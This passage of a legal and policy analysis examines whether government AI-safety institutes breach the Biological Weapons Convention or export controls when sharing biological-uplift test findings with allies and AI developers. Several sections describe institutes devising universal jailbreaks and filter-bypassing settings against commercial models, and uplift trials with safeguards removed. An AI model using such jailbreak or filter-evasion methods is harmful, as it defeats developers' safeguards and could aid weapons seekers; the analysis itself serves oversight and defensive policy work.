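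The Chemical Weapons Convention has a wider clause, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article I General Obligations*. Parties may not help "anyone" to engage in any activity the treaty forbids, which includes developing chemical weapons and making military preparations to use them. Like Article III, the clause does not mention knowledge. It matters to AI testing because both treaties cover toxins such as ricin. A sender that relied on Article III's omission of "develop" could still break the chemical treaty by sharing a finding about a toxin.

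Negotiators of the nuclear ban treaty discussed what intent or knowledge its ban on assistance required. Sweden proposed adding "intentionally", but other states refused. Austria suggested during the talks that the standard was knowledge, then declared after the treaty's adoption that the clause covered measures with "the object and purpose of actively supporting" banned activities. South Africa spoke of states that "knowingly" finance such activities.

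The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Whom a state may not help | What the helper must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention | Any state, group of states or international organization | The text does not specify |
| Article 16 on state responsibility | A state breaking an obligation that binds both states | Knowledge in the text, intent in the commentary |
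| 2007 genocide judgment | Those committing genocide | At least knowledge of their genocidal intent |
| Nuclear non-proliferation treaty | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | The text does not specify |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Anyone | The text does not specify |
| 2017 nuclear ban treaty | Anyone | The text does not specify, and negotiators mentioned both knowledge and purpose |

The strictest reading of Article III would require no mental element. Human Rights Watch's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2008) calls bans on assistance an accepted and essential part of modern weapons treaties. Human Rights Watch argues that the ban in the finished treaty on cluster munitions is absolute because the text does not limit the word "assist". The same could be said of Article III. But on that reading, a state would be in breach whenever vaccine technology it had given in good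 faith ended up in a secret weapons program, and no government could safely exchange the scientific information that Article X provides for.

Requiring intent would be too lenient, since it would excuse a government that armed a neighbor for money. The best reading of Article III requires knowledge, which fits Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the minimum the International Court of Justice set in 2007 and the Convention's focus on purpose. The government need only know the facts, so one that knew an ally was building a working germ bomb could not excuse itself by saying it thought the project lawful. A government that deliberately avoids finding out should be treated as if it knew. Britain's criminal law on transfers similarly treats a sender with reason to know of a hostile use like one who knows.

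### The case for concern

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that conducting or publishing uplift studies may inadvertently violate the Convention. More than 100 experts worked on this review of research on AI risk, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers to it. The UK institute supplied its secretariat, so the British testers should know of the warning. The review is a scientific synthesis, not a legal opinion, and its warning covers confidential sharing only by extension.

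The argument extends easily to sharing findings with allies. An institute that sends an ally a full transcript reveals more than a researcher who publishes a summary, and Article III forbids help "in any way". A more informative study shows more clearly which steps a model makes easier. The sender also loses control of the finding. American security agencies take part in the testing, and they may have purposes that the testers never discussed.

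A British scientist acting in good faith could therefore send an American colleague a transcript in which a model explains how to overcome a production problem. A defense laboratory whose lawyers interpreted "defense" broadly could then use it to reproduce part of a weapon. Britain would have contributed to a banned item even though nobody in its government had decided to.

Sharing findings only with allies is not a complete safeguard either. Zanders recalls that after the First World War some of the larger European powers helped smaller ones acquire a limited supply of chemical weapons, because they thought unequal arsenals were more dangerous than the weapons themselves. He also points out that biological technology has virtually no final stage at which its use is unmistakably military, so a sender that waits for a clear sign may never see one. An ally's policy may also change while it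 still holds the findings. A party can leave the Convention on three months' notice if it cites extraordinary events, though none has done so, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

### How far the reply goes

The sender's best argument is that there is nothing to assist if the recipient has no prohibited program. This is a good argument for the publicly documented exchanges, because the two institutes test models to measure risks and repair safeguards, and neither makes agents or weapons. The first element of a breach is therefore missing, so there is no need to interpret the mental element.

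This answer covers only what the recipient is doing at the time. It does not help with a borderline defensive project, where the dispute is about whether a prohibited program exists. The sender then has to rely on its lack of knowledge, which is harder if it has asked what the finding is for and received a frank reply.

The sender's protective purpose is a limited defense on its own. Suppose a government sends a list of dangerous prompts to a country with a known weapons program so that the country can block them on its own networks. The sender's motive is good, but it knows that the weapons scientists will read the list too. The documented exchanges are protected because both the sender and the recipient have a protective purpose.

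Intelligence sharing under the nuclear ban treaty provides a comparison. Casey-Maslen thinks the treaty allows the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, to work against the spread of nuclear weapons. But he thinks a party to the treaty would break it by gathering intelligence to help an ally choose nuclear targets, even though the members and the channel would be the same.

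A state therefore does not breach the assistance clause if it neither knows of a weapons program nor has reason to suspect one. It can still breach the clause inadvertently by knowing the facts but misjudging the law, or by sending a finding without asking an obvious question, so the warning of an inadvertent violation is partly right.

### A worked case

Suppose the UK institute tests an unreleased American model with its safeguards off and finds that the model makes one difficult step in producing a dangerous agent much easier for people with some laboratory training. The institute sends the result to its US partner, which passes it to the Defense Department. The department later shares it with a third state.

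The table gives the probable answer under the assistance clause for each level of detail. The last column assumes that the third state has a weapons program and that the sender knows about it.

| What the sender passes on | To the US institute, for testing and safeguards | To the Defense Department, for defense | To a third state with a known weapons program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment | No breach | No breach | Possible breach, if it points the program to a model it can use |
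| Scores and statistics | No breach | No breach | Probable breach, if they show which step the model makes easier |
| Test questions and prompting methods | No breach | No breach | Breach, if the program can get the model |
| Model outputs | No breach | No breach, unless the department is making a banned item and Britain knows it | Breach, if the outputs would significantly help |
| Access with safeguards off | No breach | The same as for model outputs | Breach |

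The first column does not change because the recipient has no weapons program that more detailed British help could advance. Detail still affects the risk, because if Britain were wrong about the US institute, a one-line judgment would do little harm, while a set of transcripts could do a lot.

The United States does not break the assistance clause by passing the finding to its own Defense Department, because it is not helping another state. Article I governs what the department does next. The department may use the finding to decide which vaccines or detectors it needs, and scores are usually enough for that. Transcripts are more useful to a laboratory trying to reproduce a production step. If the laboratory's work goes beyond what defense can justify, the United States breaks Article I, and Britain breaks Article III only if it knew about the project when it sent the transcripts.

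On whose knowledge counts, the International Law Commission's commentary refers to awareness in "the relevant State organ or agency" that provides the help. The UK institute is not an intelligence agency, so another part of the British government might know about a suspicious foreign project while the testers did not. Read literally, the commentary would let a state avoid responsibility by keeping its testers ignorant. Applying it that way to Article III would be odd, because the article binds the state as a whole. It would be sensible for the institute to consult officials who follow foreign weapons programs before it sends detailed results.

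The answer changes most when the findings go on to a third state. The United States is then the sender, and the clause applies again to what American officials know. If the third state is a party with a purely defensive program, the answers are the same as in the first two columns. If it has a weapons program, even a short judgment might save it months of trying other models. A prompting method would help it little if it could not obtain the model, but a great deal if the model were free to download. Access with the safeguards off would let it generate any outputs it wanted.

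Britain did not send anything to the third state, but "in any way" is broad enough to cover indirect help. If Britain knew from the start that the Americans would pass the transcripts to a weapons program, the extra step probably would not excuse it. If Britain learned of this only afterward, sending the first batch remains lawful, but it would send the next batch knowing where the material was going.

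The hardest case is when a government suspects the recipient of weapons work without being sure. Many governments have such suspicions about others, and the 2007 judgment suggests that suspicion is not knowledge. A government that chose not to examine strong evidence is in a different position. The parties have also stated that governments should authorize relevant transfers only for permitted uses. This supports caution, since a government can hardly apply that statement without looking into the recipient's purpose.

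### Allies outside the Convention

Israel is the most prominent American ally that has neither signed nor joined the Convention. It already takes part in international discussion of AI risk and nominated a member of the expert panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. Suppose Britain or the United States wanted to send it an uplift finding.

Article I does not bind Israel, so Israel would not break a treaty promise by making a biological weapon. Britain would still breach Article III by knowingly helping Israel to make one, because the assistance clause also covers help to non-parties. Casey-Maslen reaches the same conclusion about the nuclear ban treaty, under which a party may not help a non-party do what the treaty prohibits.

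Article 16 on state responsibility produces a different result because it applies only if the helper and the recipient are under the same obligation. A weapon that was lawful for Israel would not trigger it. Customary law may narrow this gap in practice. The Center for Global Security Research's *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition* (2026) concludes that custom binds North Korea, which has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, to the ban on using chemical weapons. By similar reasoning, custom would forbid Israel to use biological weapons. It is less clear that custom also forbids making or holding them, which is the conduct Article III's assistance clause concerns.

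Cooperation on defense remains possible. During the negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty, Switzerland listed activities that the ban on assistance would not cover, one of which was research on protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "including cooperation with States not party". The ICRC accepts this list if the help does not contribute significantly to a banned activity and the mental element is absent. The allies treated France similarly before it joined the Convention.

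The main difference between sharing with a party to the Convention and sharing with a non-party is how much the sender can know about the recipient's intentions. A party has promised not to make biological weapons and is supposed to report on its biodefense work each year. These commitments are weak evidence of peaceful intent, since the Soviet Union ran its secret weapons program while it was a party, but a sender can at least cite them. Israel is not a party and has made neither commitment under the Convention, so a sender would need other evidence, such as a written assurance about purpose or direct knowledge of the laboratory that will use the finding. A sender would need little such evidence to share scores that help a health ministry plan, but much more to share a transcript that explains how to overcome a production problem. It's hard to think of a defensive need that would justify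 sending such a transcript.

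## Could passing findings to an AI developer breach Article III?

Sending a finding to an AI developer is less likely to breach Article III than sending the same finding to a government, even though developers receive the most detailed findings on record. The assistance clause does not list companies among the recipients a state may not help, and the transfer clause covers companies but lists only physical items. This can change if the company works for a government's weapons program or passes findings to one. Other rules, chiefly a 2004 Security Council resolution, deal with private groups that want biological weapons for themselves.

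### Where a company fits in the two clauses

Britain would break the transfer clause if the UK institute sent OpenAI a vial of toxin that had no peaceful justification. On the narrower reading of "transfer", neither clause would apply if the institute sent a transcript in which a model explains how to make the toxin.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private group's conduct counts as the state's own when the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. That rule determines who is responsible for an act, while Article III concerns who receives help, but the same test is a sensible way to tell whether helping a company amounts to helping its government. A developer that sells a defense ministry the same chatbot it sells to banks would not meet the test, but one that builds a biology model to the ministry's specification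 might, at least for that project.

Because the assistance clause forbids help "in any way", a government would also break it by sending findings to a foreign developer, knowing the developer would pass them to a state weapons program. The breach would require the same knowledge as if the government had dealt with the other state directly.

### Does the Review Conferences' reading close the gap?

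The parties' statement that Article III covers recipients at the sub-national level is the best argument that the assistance clause also applies to help given to companies. The BWC Review Conference repeated the statement in 2011. But the wording of the 1996 declaration suggests that the statement concerned only the transfer clause. The next paragraph of the 2011 declaration supports this reading, because it uses the phrase "any recipient whatsoever" only for "direct and indirect transfers".

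The wider reading matters when a private recipient wants a weapon, but it would make little difference to an AI developer. The assistance clause forbids helping a recipient "to manufacture or otherwise acquire" a banned item, and a company that uses a finding to block dangerous answers does neither. The 2011 declaration also asks states to authorize transfers only when the Convention permits the intended use, and repairing a safeguard is plainly a permitted use.

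### What Resolution 1540 adds

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was such a recipient. It tried to produce biological weapons before it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Pearson and Sims, in *National Implementation Measures*, cite the attack as a sign that states need criminal laws against private weapons-making. Read literally, Article III would not have barred a foreign government from coaching the cult's scientists, as long as it sent them no agents or equipment.

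The Security Council addressed this gap on 28 April 2004 with *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004). Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by a disarmament group, describes its purpose as dealing with the danger that non-state actors would obtain weapons of mass destruction. The council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allowed it to lay down binding rules, as a Chatham House briefing explains. The resolution contains three main duties:

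- States must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to develop, make, obtain, hold, move or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.
- States must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, to attempt them, or to assist or finance them.
- States must control related materials, including through export controls and checks on the final user.

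The first duty is wider than the assistance clause because it covers help to private recipients and weapons development. Its main limit is the word "attempt". A developer that tests whether its model could help a terrorist is not itself trying to obtain a weapon, so an institute that gives it findings is not supporting a prohibited attempt. Even if the developer's model can write weapons instructions, a general-purpose AI model is not a biological weapon, and the developer is using the finding to stop such answers.

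The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities it covers. A private developer could fit that definition, although one testing its model under a government agreement could claim lawful authority. This classification matters only if the company wants a weapon. An institute would still need to know who was behind an unfamiliar startup before sending it detailed findings, since a group seeking weapons could pose as an AI company.

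The third duty can apply to knowledge, because "related materials" include technology that could help someone design or produce a weapon, if a relevant treaty, multilateral arrangement or national control list covers it. Such a list might include detailed production instructions but is unlikely to include a success rate. The resolution therefore gives governments a way to control know-how that the transfer clause, on the narrower reading, does not cover.

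Security Council Resolution 1540 does not change what Article III means. Its definition of "related materials" applies only to the resolution. It also provides that its obligations do not conflict with or alter the rights and duties of the Convention's parties. In 2011 the parties called the resolution consistent with the Convention, but they did so when discussing Article IV and left their statements on Article III unchanged.

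### The duty to police private conduct

Article IV requires governments to prevent banned activities wherever they have jurisdiction or control, including at private companies. The United States must therefore prevent anyone at an American developer from making a biological weapon, whether or not the person got the idea from an institute's findings.

In 2011 the parties called for national laws that apply to companies as well as individuals and, where a state's constitution and international law allow, to what its nationals do abroad. They also noted the value of measures to stop "anyone" from transferring agents, toxins, equipment or their means of delivery for non-peaceful purposes. This partly makes up for Article IV's failure to mention transfers. But "notes the value" is weaker than a call for action, and the passage again lists physical things.

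Article IV also gives states a reason to share findings with developers. Suppose the UK institute discovers that a popular American chatbot gives usable help with a biological weapon. Article IV requires Britain to prevent people in Britain from acquiring such weapons, and many of them can use the chatbot. Telling the developer is probably the quickest way to remove the danger. Britain could choose another way without breaching Article IV, which leaves each state to choose its own measures. But it would be strange to read Article III as forbidding a step that helps a state do what Article IV requires.

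### Three directions of sharing

An institute can pass findings to a domestic or foreign company, and a company can pass them to a government. Article III does not mention borders, so a state can breach the transfer clause by giving a banned agent to a private laboratory in its own country. Borders do affect export controls, and they determine which government must police the company afterward.

| Direction | Documented example | Does it cross a border? | Whose Article III promise is involved? |
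|---|---|---|---|
| Institute to a company in its own country | The US institute's test results for Anthropic and OpenAI | No | The United States', because its institute is the sender |
| Institute to a foreign company | The UK institute's vulnerability reports to OpenAI | Yes | Britain's, because its institute is the sender |
| Company to a government | OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 for the US government | Only if the government is foreign | None directly, because a company is not a party |

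The UK institute routinely sends findings abroad. UK AISI reports that the British government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and that each includes a commitment to work with the institute. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent. A finding sent to DeepMind's London office stays in Britain at first, but the company could pass it to colleagues in California without any further decision by the institute.

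Once a British finding reaches a company in the United States, American agencies may obtain it too. Any resulting help to the United States would be indirect, but the same test would apply as when Britain shares a finding with the American government. Sharing findings with a Russian developer would call for more caution, because the United States has accused Russia of breaking the Convention. A British official who believed that accusation would have to ask whether the company could keep the findings from the Russian government.

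Companies also give governments their own findings. In June 2026 OpenAI showed the US government what its GPT-5.6 models could do before releasing them. The government asked OpenAI to release them first to a small group of trusted partners, and it did. No state transferred anything, and the US government did not acquire an agent or a weapon by learning about a model.

A government can breach Article III by taking part when a company sends findings to a foreign weapons program. The United States would be assisting such a program if it told a developer to send detailed findings there, or approved the export knowing what the program was. If the company acted alone, the American government would not have broken the assistance clause, though the company might have committed a crime under the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989.

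### What developers do with a finding

The best-documented repair came before the July 2025 release of ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The UK institute found seven universal attacks on the system, and OpenAI patched all of them before the release, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI says it strengthened its monitors by testing them against universal jailbreaks the institute had found. The institute also found settings that let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering the filters, and OpenAI changed them.

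OpenAI probably learned little biology from these reports, because its own staff could have produced the same dangerous answers by switching the safeguards off. It mainly learned how outsiders might get past its filters.

A government expert's opinion of an answer may be more sensitive. A developer can make its model explain how to overcome an obstacle in making a weapon, but may have no way to tell whether the explanation is right. An expert who marks it correct supplies that information. Anthropic gave government testers models with no safeguards, partly so that they could score harmful outputs precisely. Such a score contains no instructions, but someone who had it along with the transcript could learn whether to trust the instructions there. An institute can usually describe a weakness in the filters without telling the company whether the model's answers were correct.

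It is uncertain how much the repairs achieved. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* summarizes OpenAI's own tests, in which the model's training prevented bad outputs for 88 and 97 percent of the inputs in two sets, and a monitor scored 84 percent on another. It notes that the published evidence didn't show how hard it would be to find new flaws after OpenAI had fixed the ones its testers found. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK institute later reported universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though robustness varied widely, usually with how much effort the company had put into its defenses.

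These doubts weaken the practical case for sharing more than the legal case, because a repair can have a protective purpose even if it is incomplete. That purpose is harder to rely on when a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the developer can strengthen its next version but can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded. A detailed account of how to defeat the old version would then protect the public less and could remain useful to an attacker for longer.

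While testing several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, the US and UK institutes devised a universal jailbreak that evaded the company's usual detection methods. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards to address that whole type of weakness rather than just patching the one attack.

Findings can also affect whether and how a company releases a model. OpenAI classed ChatGPT Agent as a high biological risk as a precaution. OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu told Fortune (2025) that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but had activated extra safeguards. Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons.

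Anthropic had described its own uplift trials in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and the groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. The trial tested only written planning, and an earlier laboratory trial with eight people had found no uplift. In the same paper, Anthropic credits the US and UK institutes with useful insights but does not attribute the decision on Opus 4 to them.

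A developer usually publishes its assessment in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it was treating the models as high risk in biology and chemistry. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI concedes that such ratings rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make weapons. A rating is therefore less informative to a hostile government than it may appear, though it could still point that government toward a capable model.

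### Where lawful sharing can go wrong

Repairing safeguards gives a company a reason to keep dangerous material. OpenAI measured its monitors against the UK institute's jailbreaks, and a developer has to rerun old attacks to check whether a later change has made them work again. Engineers, policy staff and outside contractors may all need some access. If the test files contain the model's answers as well as the attacks, each additional reader could learn something that is still dangerous after the original patch.

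A thief could use the same files even after the developer fixes the filter, because an attack that no longer works on one model might work on another, and correct answers about biology stay correct. The institutes hold valuable material too, since Anthropic gave them documents on its safeguard design, known vulnerabilities and the specific requests it prohibits. Theft by a hostile state would not normally make the original exchange a breach, because the sender neither transferred a banned item to the thief nor knowingly helped it. A government would have a much weaker defense if it kept sending transcripts to a company it knew a weapons program had penetrated.

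Foreign weapons programs can read a published system card as easily as the public can, and Article III's parties have not agreed on an exception for material that a company publishes online. But most published findings are ratings and scores, which help a weapons program far less than working instructions would. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 50 experts, several of whom wanted general findings published and sensitive details kept in protected channels. That division suits developers' needs, because a company can explain why it added a safeguard without publishing the attack that defeated the old one.

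Reuse in defense work raises the harder legal problem because a state can again become the recipient. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI plans to give trusted institutions working on defense access to advanced biological capabilities. Anthropic said in 2025 that it let some users work with models without its classifiers restricting the outputs. Both policies show that developers intend to give selected customers more access than the public gets, but neither shows a company using an institute's findings to build a military product.

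Suppose the UK institute sends an American developer transcripts that show where a model's laboratory advice fails. The developer uses them to block dangerous requests, but also corrects the advice and sells the improved model to the Defense Department. Britain's position under Article III is then much the same as if it had sent the transcripts directly to the department. It depends on what the department does with the model and what Britain knew.

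If the developer sold the improved model to a third country with a secret weapons program that neither Britain nor the United States knew about, both governments would have a good defense under Article III. Article IV does not expressly require the United States to stop a company from helping a foreign program. Resolution 1540's duty to control exports applies more directly, but only if a relevant treaty, arrangement or control list covers the model or its technical data.

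## Which rules and safeguards govern the sharing of such findings?

Export controls are the main way governments put Article III into national law, and the Review Conferences have asked every party to adopt them. The controls cover know-how as well as goods, but officials wrote them for pathogens, laboratory machines and manuals, so how they apply to the output of an AI model is often unclear. Testers and developers can add their own safeguards, such as restricting who reads a finding or testing with harmless substitutes. These lower the risk of helping a weapons program but often make the finding less useful to a partner or developer.

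### The Australia Group

African states, as well as rich exporting countries, have called for export controls. At a conference in Nairobi in November 2025, the African States Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (2025) adopted a *Declaration by the representatives of African States Parties*. The declaration is not legally binding. It repeats the Review Conferences' call for effective export controls and their warning against using Article III to restrict peaceful transfers.

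The most detailed common standard comes from the Australia Group, an informal body of 42 countries and the European Union that includes Britain and the United States but not Russia. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) traces the group to 1985, after a UN investigation during the Iran–Iraq war found that materials for chemical weapons had come from several Western countries. The group added biological weapons to its remit in 1991. Its members agree on common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, but each government writes the controls into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

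The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) present the group's export controls as consistent with Article III and apply them to "tangible and intangible transfers". A government that follows them considers the recipient country's biological activities, the stated use, any past diversion of goods and the recipient's own export controls. It refuses the transfer if it concludes that the item is meant for a weapons program or that there is a significant risk of diversion. This test is stricter than Article III's assistance clause, which a state probably breaches only if it knows about the weapons program, so a licensing officer may have to refuse a transfer that would not breach the treaty.

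The guidelines also contain a "catch-all" rule for unlisted items. An exporter needs permission if its government has warned it that an item may be intended for biological weapons, and must alert the government if it is aware of such a purpose itself. Because the rule depends on what the recipient intends, it can apply to AI findings that no list mentions.

### What counts as controlled know-how

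The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers "technology" directly associated with the listed pathogens, toxins and equipment, as far as national law permits. Technology means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It includes written instructions, formulas and designs, as well as training, consulting and advice given in conversation. Emailing controlled technology abroad, or explaining it by telephone to someone abroad, counts as exporting it.

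The export rules cover "development", which means every stage before production, including design research. Article III's assistance clause omits development, so the export rules apply to earlier work than the treaty's wording does. The export rules exempt information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

American law is similar. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The regulations define technology as information, in any form, necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item, according to *Technology Definitions* from DTSA, the Pentagon's export control office. A further condition, according to the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*,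 is that the technology must be "required" for an item on the Commerce Department's control list.

According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the regulations. But the regulations do cover certain activities by Americans, anywhere in the world, that relate to the spread of biological weapons. An American who advised a foreign weapons program could therefore break them without sending any listed technology.

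The State Department runs a separate set of rules for arms exports. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff that these rules cover classified information about military items but exclude general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities. A classified assessment of how an AI model would help build a munition could come under these rules, even if it contained too little detail to count as technology.

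Britain's control list is based on a regulation inherited from the European Union, and the UK government's (2025) version marks the entries that come from the Australia Group. British controls also apply to technology sent abroad electronically, so if one of the UK institute's reports to OpenAI contained controlled technology, sending it by email would not exempt it.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation can count as a release, as can letting the person inspect equipment in a way that reveals the technology. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain protected statuses, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*.

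US export rules affect the staff exchanges that the British and American institutes said in 2024 they would explore. Suppose a British scientist who once held Russian citizenship spends a year at the US institute. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the commerce rules consider only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so releasing controlled technology to her counts as an export to Britain. The arms rules consider every citizenship she has held, so the release would also count as an export to Russia. Britain has no equally broad rule, but it restricts transfers inside the country if the sender knows that the technology is intended for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

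### How secrecy can bring a finding under the rules

American export rules do not cover unclassified technology that is available to the public without restriction. They also exempt the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A scientist can send a draft on AI uplift to a foreign journal without a license, as long as she intends it to become public if the journal accepts it. Research results from a federal agency's own scientists qualify too, even if the agency reviews them before release.

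Once an institution decides to restrict technology in its research results, the exemption ends and the regulations apply to that technology. An institute that withholds a dangerous transcript for safety may therefore need a license to show it to an ally, although it would have needed none to publish it online. The rule makes sense for ordinary research, because controlling what anyone can download achieves little. For uplift findings, however, it penalizes researchers who withhold dangerous results, and nothing in the exemption itself stops a careless researcher from publishing them.

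The Australia Group's exception for basic research covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed toward a practical goal. An uplift test has a practical goal, to measure a risk or repair a safeguard, so it fits the exception badly even if the tester plans to publish everything.

### Would a finding need a license?

The table applies these definitions to the five levels of detail. It assumes the recipient is an allied institute or a developer with no connection to a weapons program. If the sender knew of such a connection, the catch-all rule could apply at any level.

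| Level of detail | Is a license likely to be necessary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment | No | Nobody needs a verdict on a model to make a listed agent |
| Scores and statistics | No | They show how often people or models succeeded, without explaining how |
| Test questions and prompting methods | Usually not | A jailbreak is information about a model, and no biological list includes chatbots, but an answer key with unpublished production details could need a license |
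| Model outputs | Sometimes | Correct, unpublished instructions for producing a listed pathogen or toxin fit the definition of technology |
| Access with safeguards off | Unclear | The model is on no biological list, but it could produce controlled technology during the test |

The definitions depend on the content of the information and do not mention who or what wrote it, so a chatbot's instructions presumably count in the same way as a scientist's. Three other problems with model outputs are harder to resolve.

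A tester who has not checked a transcript cannot tell whether it contains controlled technology, partly because the model may be wrong. False instructions are not "necessary" for producing anything, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues the models often supplied wrong sequences. The case for requiring a license is much stronger once an expert has marked the answer correct.

A model can also assemble public facts into something new. Each fact may be in the public domain even though no published source contains the complete procedure. An exporter could argue that the transcript contains nothing secret, and a licensing officer could reply that nobody had made the procedure public. The Australia Group's definition, which exempts technology that "has been made available without restrictions", does not settle the point.

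The third problem is that American rules require the same permission for giving someone a password or other means of access to controlled technology as for exporting it. The rules were designed for stored files, which an exporter can classify before sharing. When an American developer gives a British tester a login to a model, neither knows beforehand what the model will write. The US government has avoided the question of how to classify such output at least once by restricting whole models, as it did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026.

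The closest entry on the biological list covers software for machines that make DNA, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A specialized biology model connected to such a machine might qualify, but an ordinary chatbot would not. In June 2026, the Australia Group (2026) reported that members had discussed AI and noted its benefits and risks, but it announced no control specific to AI.

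Brockmann reports that critics attribute such delays to the group meeting at most twice a year, deciding by consensus and lacking high-level political support. He adds that a new technology's technical features may change too quickly for a list to describe them. He recommends that the group explain the limits of lists more openly and make more use of other controls for know-how. This advice suits model outputs, which vary from one prompt to the next. Relying on the catch-all rule creates uncertainty, because a tester has to judge the recipient's intentions without a list to consult.

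### What a license proves

Officials consider the recipient and the stated purpose when they grant a license, so a license does not establish that the content is harmless. They may approve a detailed transcript because it is going to a trusted laboratory.

The check is lighter for close allies. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, a government may use faster procedures for countries with "consistently excellent non proliferation credentials". American regulations contain license exceptions, some for cooperating governments, although these exclude certain sensitive items. Britain issues open licenses that cover many shipments at once. Under such arrangements, officials assess a country in advance and may never look at the particular office that receives a finding. The arrangements therefore offer little protection against the main risk in the UK–US exchange, that a finding moves from a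 testing body to a defense laboratory with a questionable project.

Case-by-case licensing would be a better check, but it would be slow. A separate application for each of the UK institute's 2025 vulnerability reports could have delayed OpenAI's repairs until after the products were on sale. A single license for the whole project, with named recipients and a stated purpose, would suit this work better.

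### Limiting who reads a finding

A government can classify a finding, which makes it harder for a hostile state to obtain by restricting it to people who have security clearance and need it for their work. Classification is not evidence of a peaceful purpose, however, since a weapons program would classify its results too. It also makes the problem harder to fix, because many engineers at AI companies lack clearance. If another party to the Convention accuses the sender of helping a weapons program, the sender may be unable to release the document that would disprove the accusation. Neither institute appears to have published its rules for handling biological findings, so outsiders cannot judge how well they manage these problems.

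A company can also use a lighter measure, a list of named readers. The list is good evidence that the sender checked the recipients, especially if it records each person's job and reason for access. It works less well as more people need access. A very short list may also leave out the officials who follow foreign weapons programs, who are the most likely to notice a problem with a recipient.

Limits on onward transfer restrict what a recipient can pass on to others. The Australia Group's guidelines give a government three choices before it authorizes an export. It can satisfy itself that the recipient won't re-export the item, satisfy itself that the recipient's government would control any re-export under the same guidelines, or obtain a promise that the recipient will ask for consent before re-exporting. For a detailed finding, the consent rule is the strongest. If Britain had insisted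 on it, the US Defense Department could not properly pass British transcripts to a third country without asking Britain first.

A consent rule has a legal consequence for the sender as well, because once Britain receives a request naming the third country, it can no longer claim not to know where its material is going. The rule also slows urgent warnings, for example when several health ministries need to hear about a dangerous model on the same day. An institute can reduce this delay by letting partners pass on short judgments freely and requiring consent only for methods and transcripts.

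An ally can undermine another's refusal to share a finding by sharing a similar one itself. Members of the Australia Group agree to consult before approving an export that is essentially identical to one another member has refused. But the policy defines such exports in terms of agents, chemicals and equipment, and it doesn't cover refusals under the catch-all rule. If Britain refused to send a transcript to a laboratory it had doubts about, another member with a similar transcript would have no clear duty to consult Britain before sending its own.

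### Testing with harmless substitutes

A tester can also make the content itself safer by choosing a harmless task. In the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees without laboratory experience tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. The researchers' first criterion for choosing a task was safety, and they wanted one in which no likely mistake could create a hazard.

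The pilot also shows that a safe task can be too easy to measure how much AI helps. Ideally, almost nobody would complete the task without AI, since otherwise AI has little room to help. Three of the five people without AI finished within two attempts, compared with four of the five with it. The researchers, who also advised participants who got stuck, concluded that the task separated the groups poorly. They proposed making such tasks harder with short deadlines, missing materials or mislabeled samples. These changes add difficulty without adding danger, but they may measure puzzle-solving skill more than the skill an attacker would need.

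A transcript about a harmless bacterium will rarely need a license, because it is not directly associated with a listed pathogen. It would also be of little use to a state weapons program with trained staff. Some risk remains, because the researchers chose a procedure that could resemble steps useful to a malicious actor.

### Publishing the result without the record

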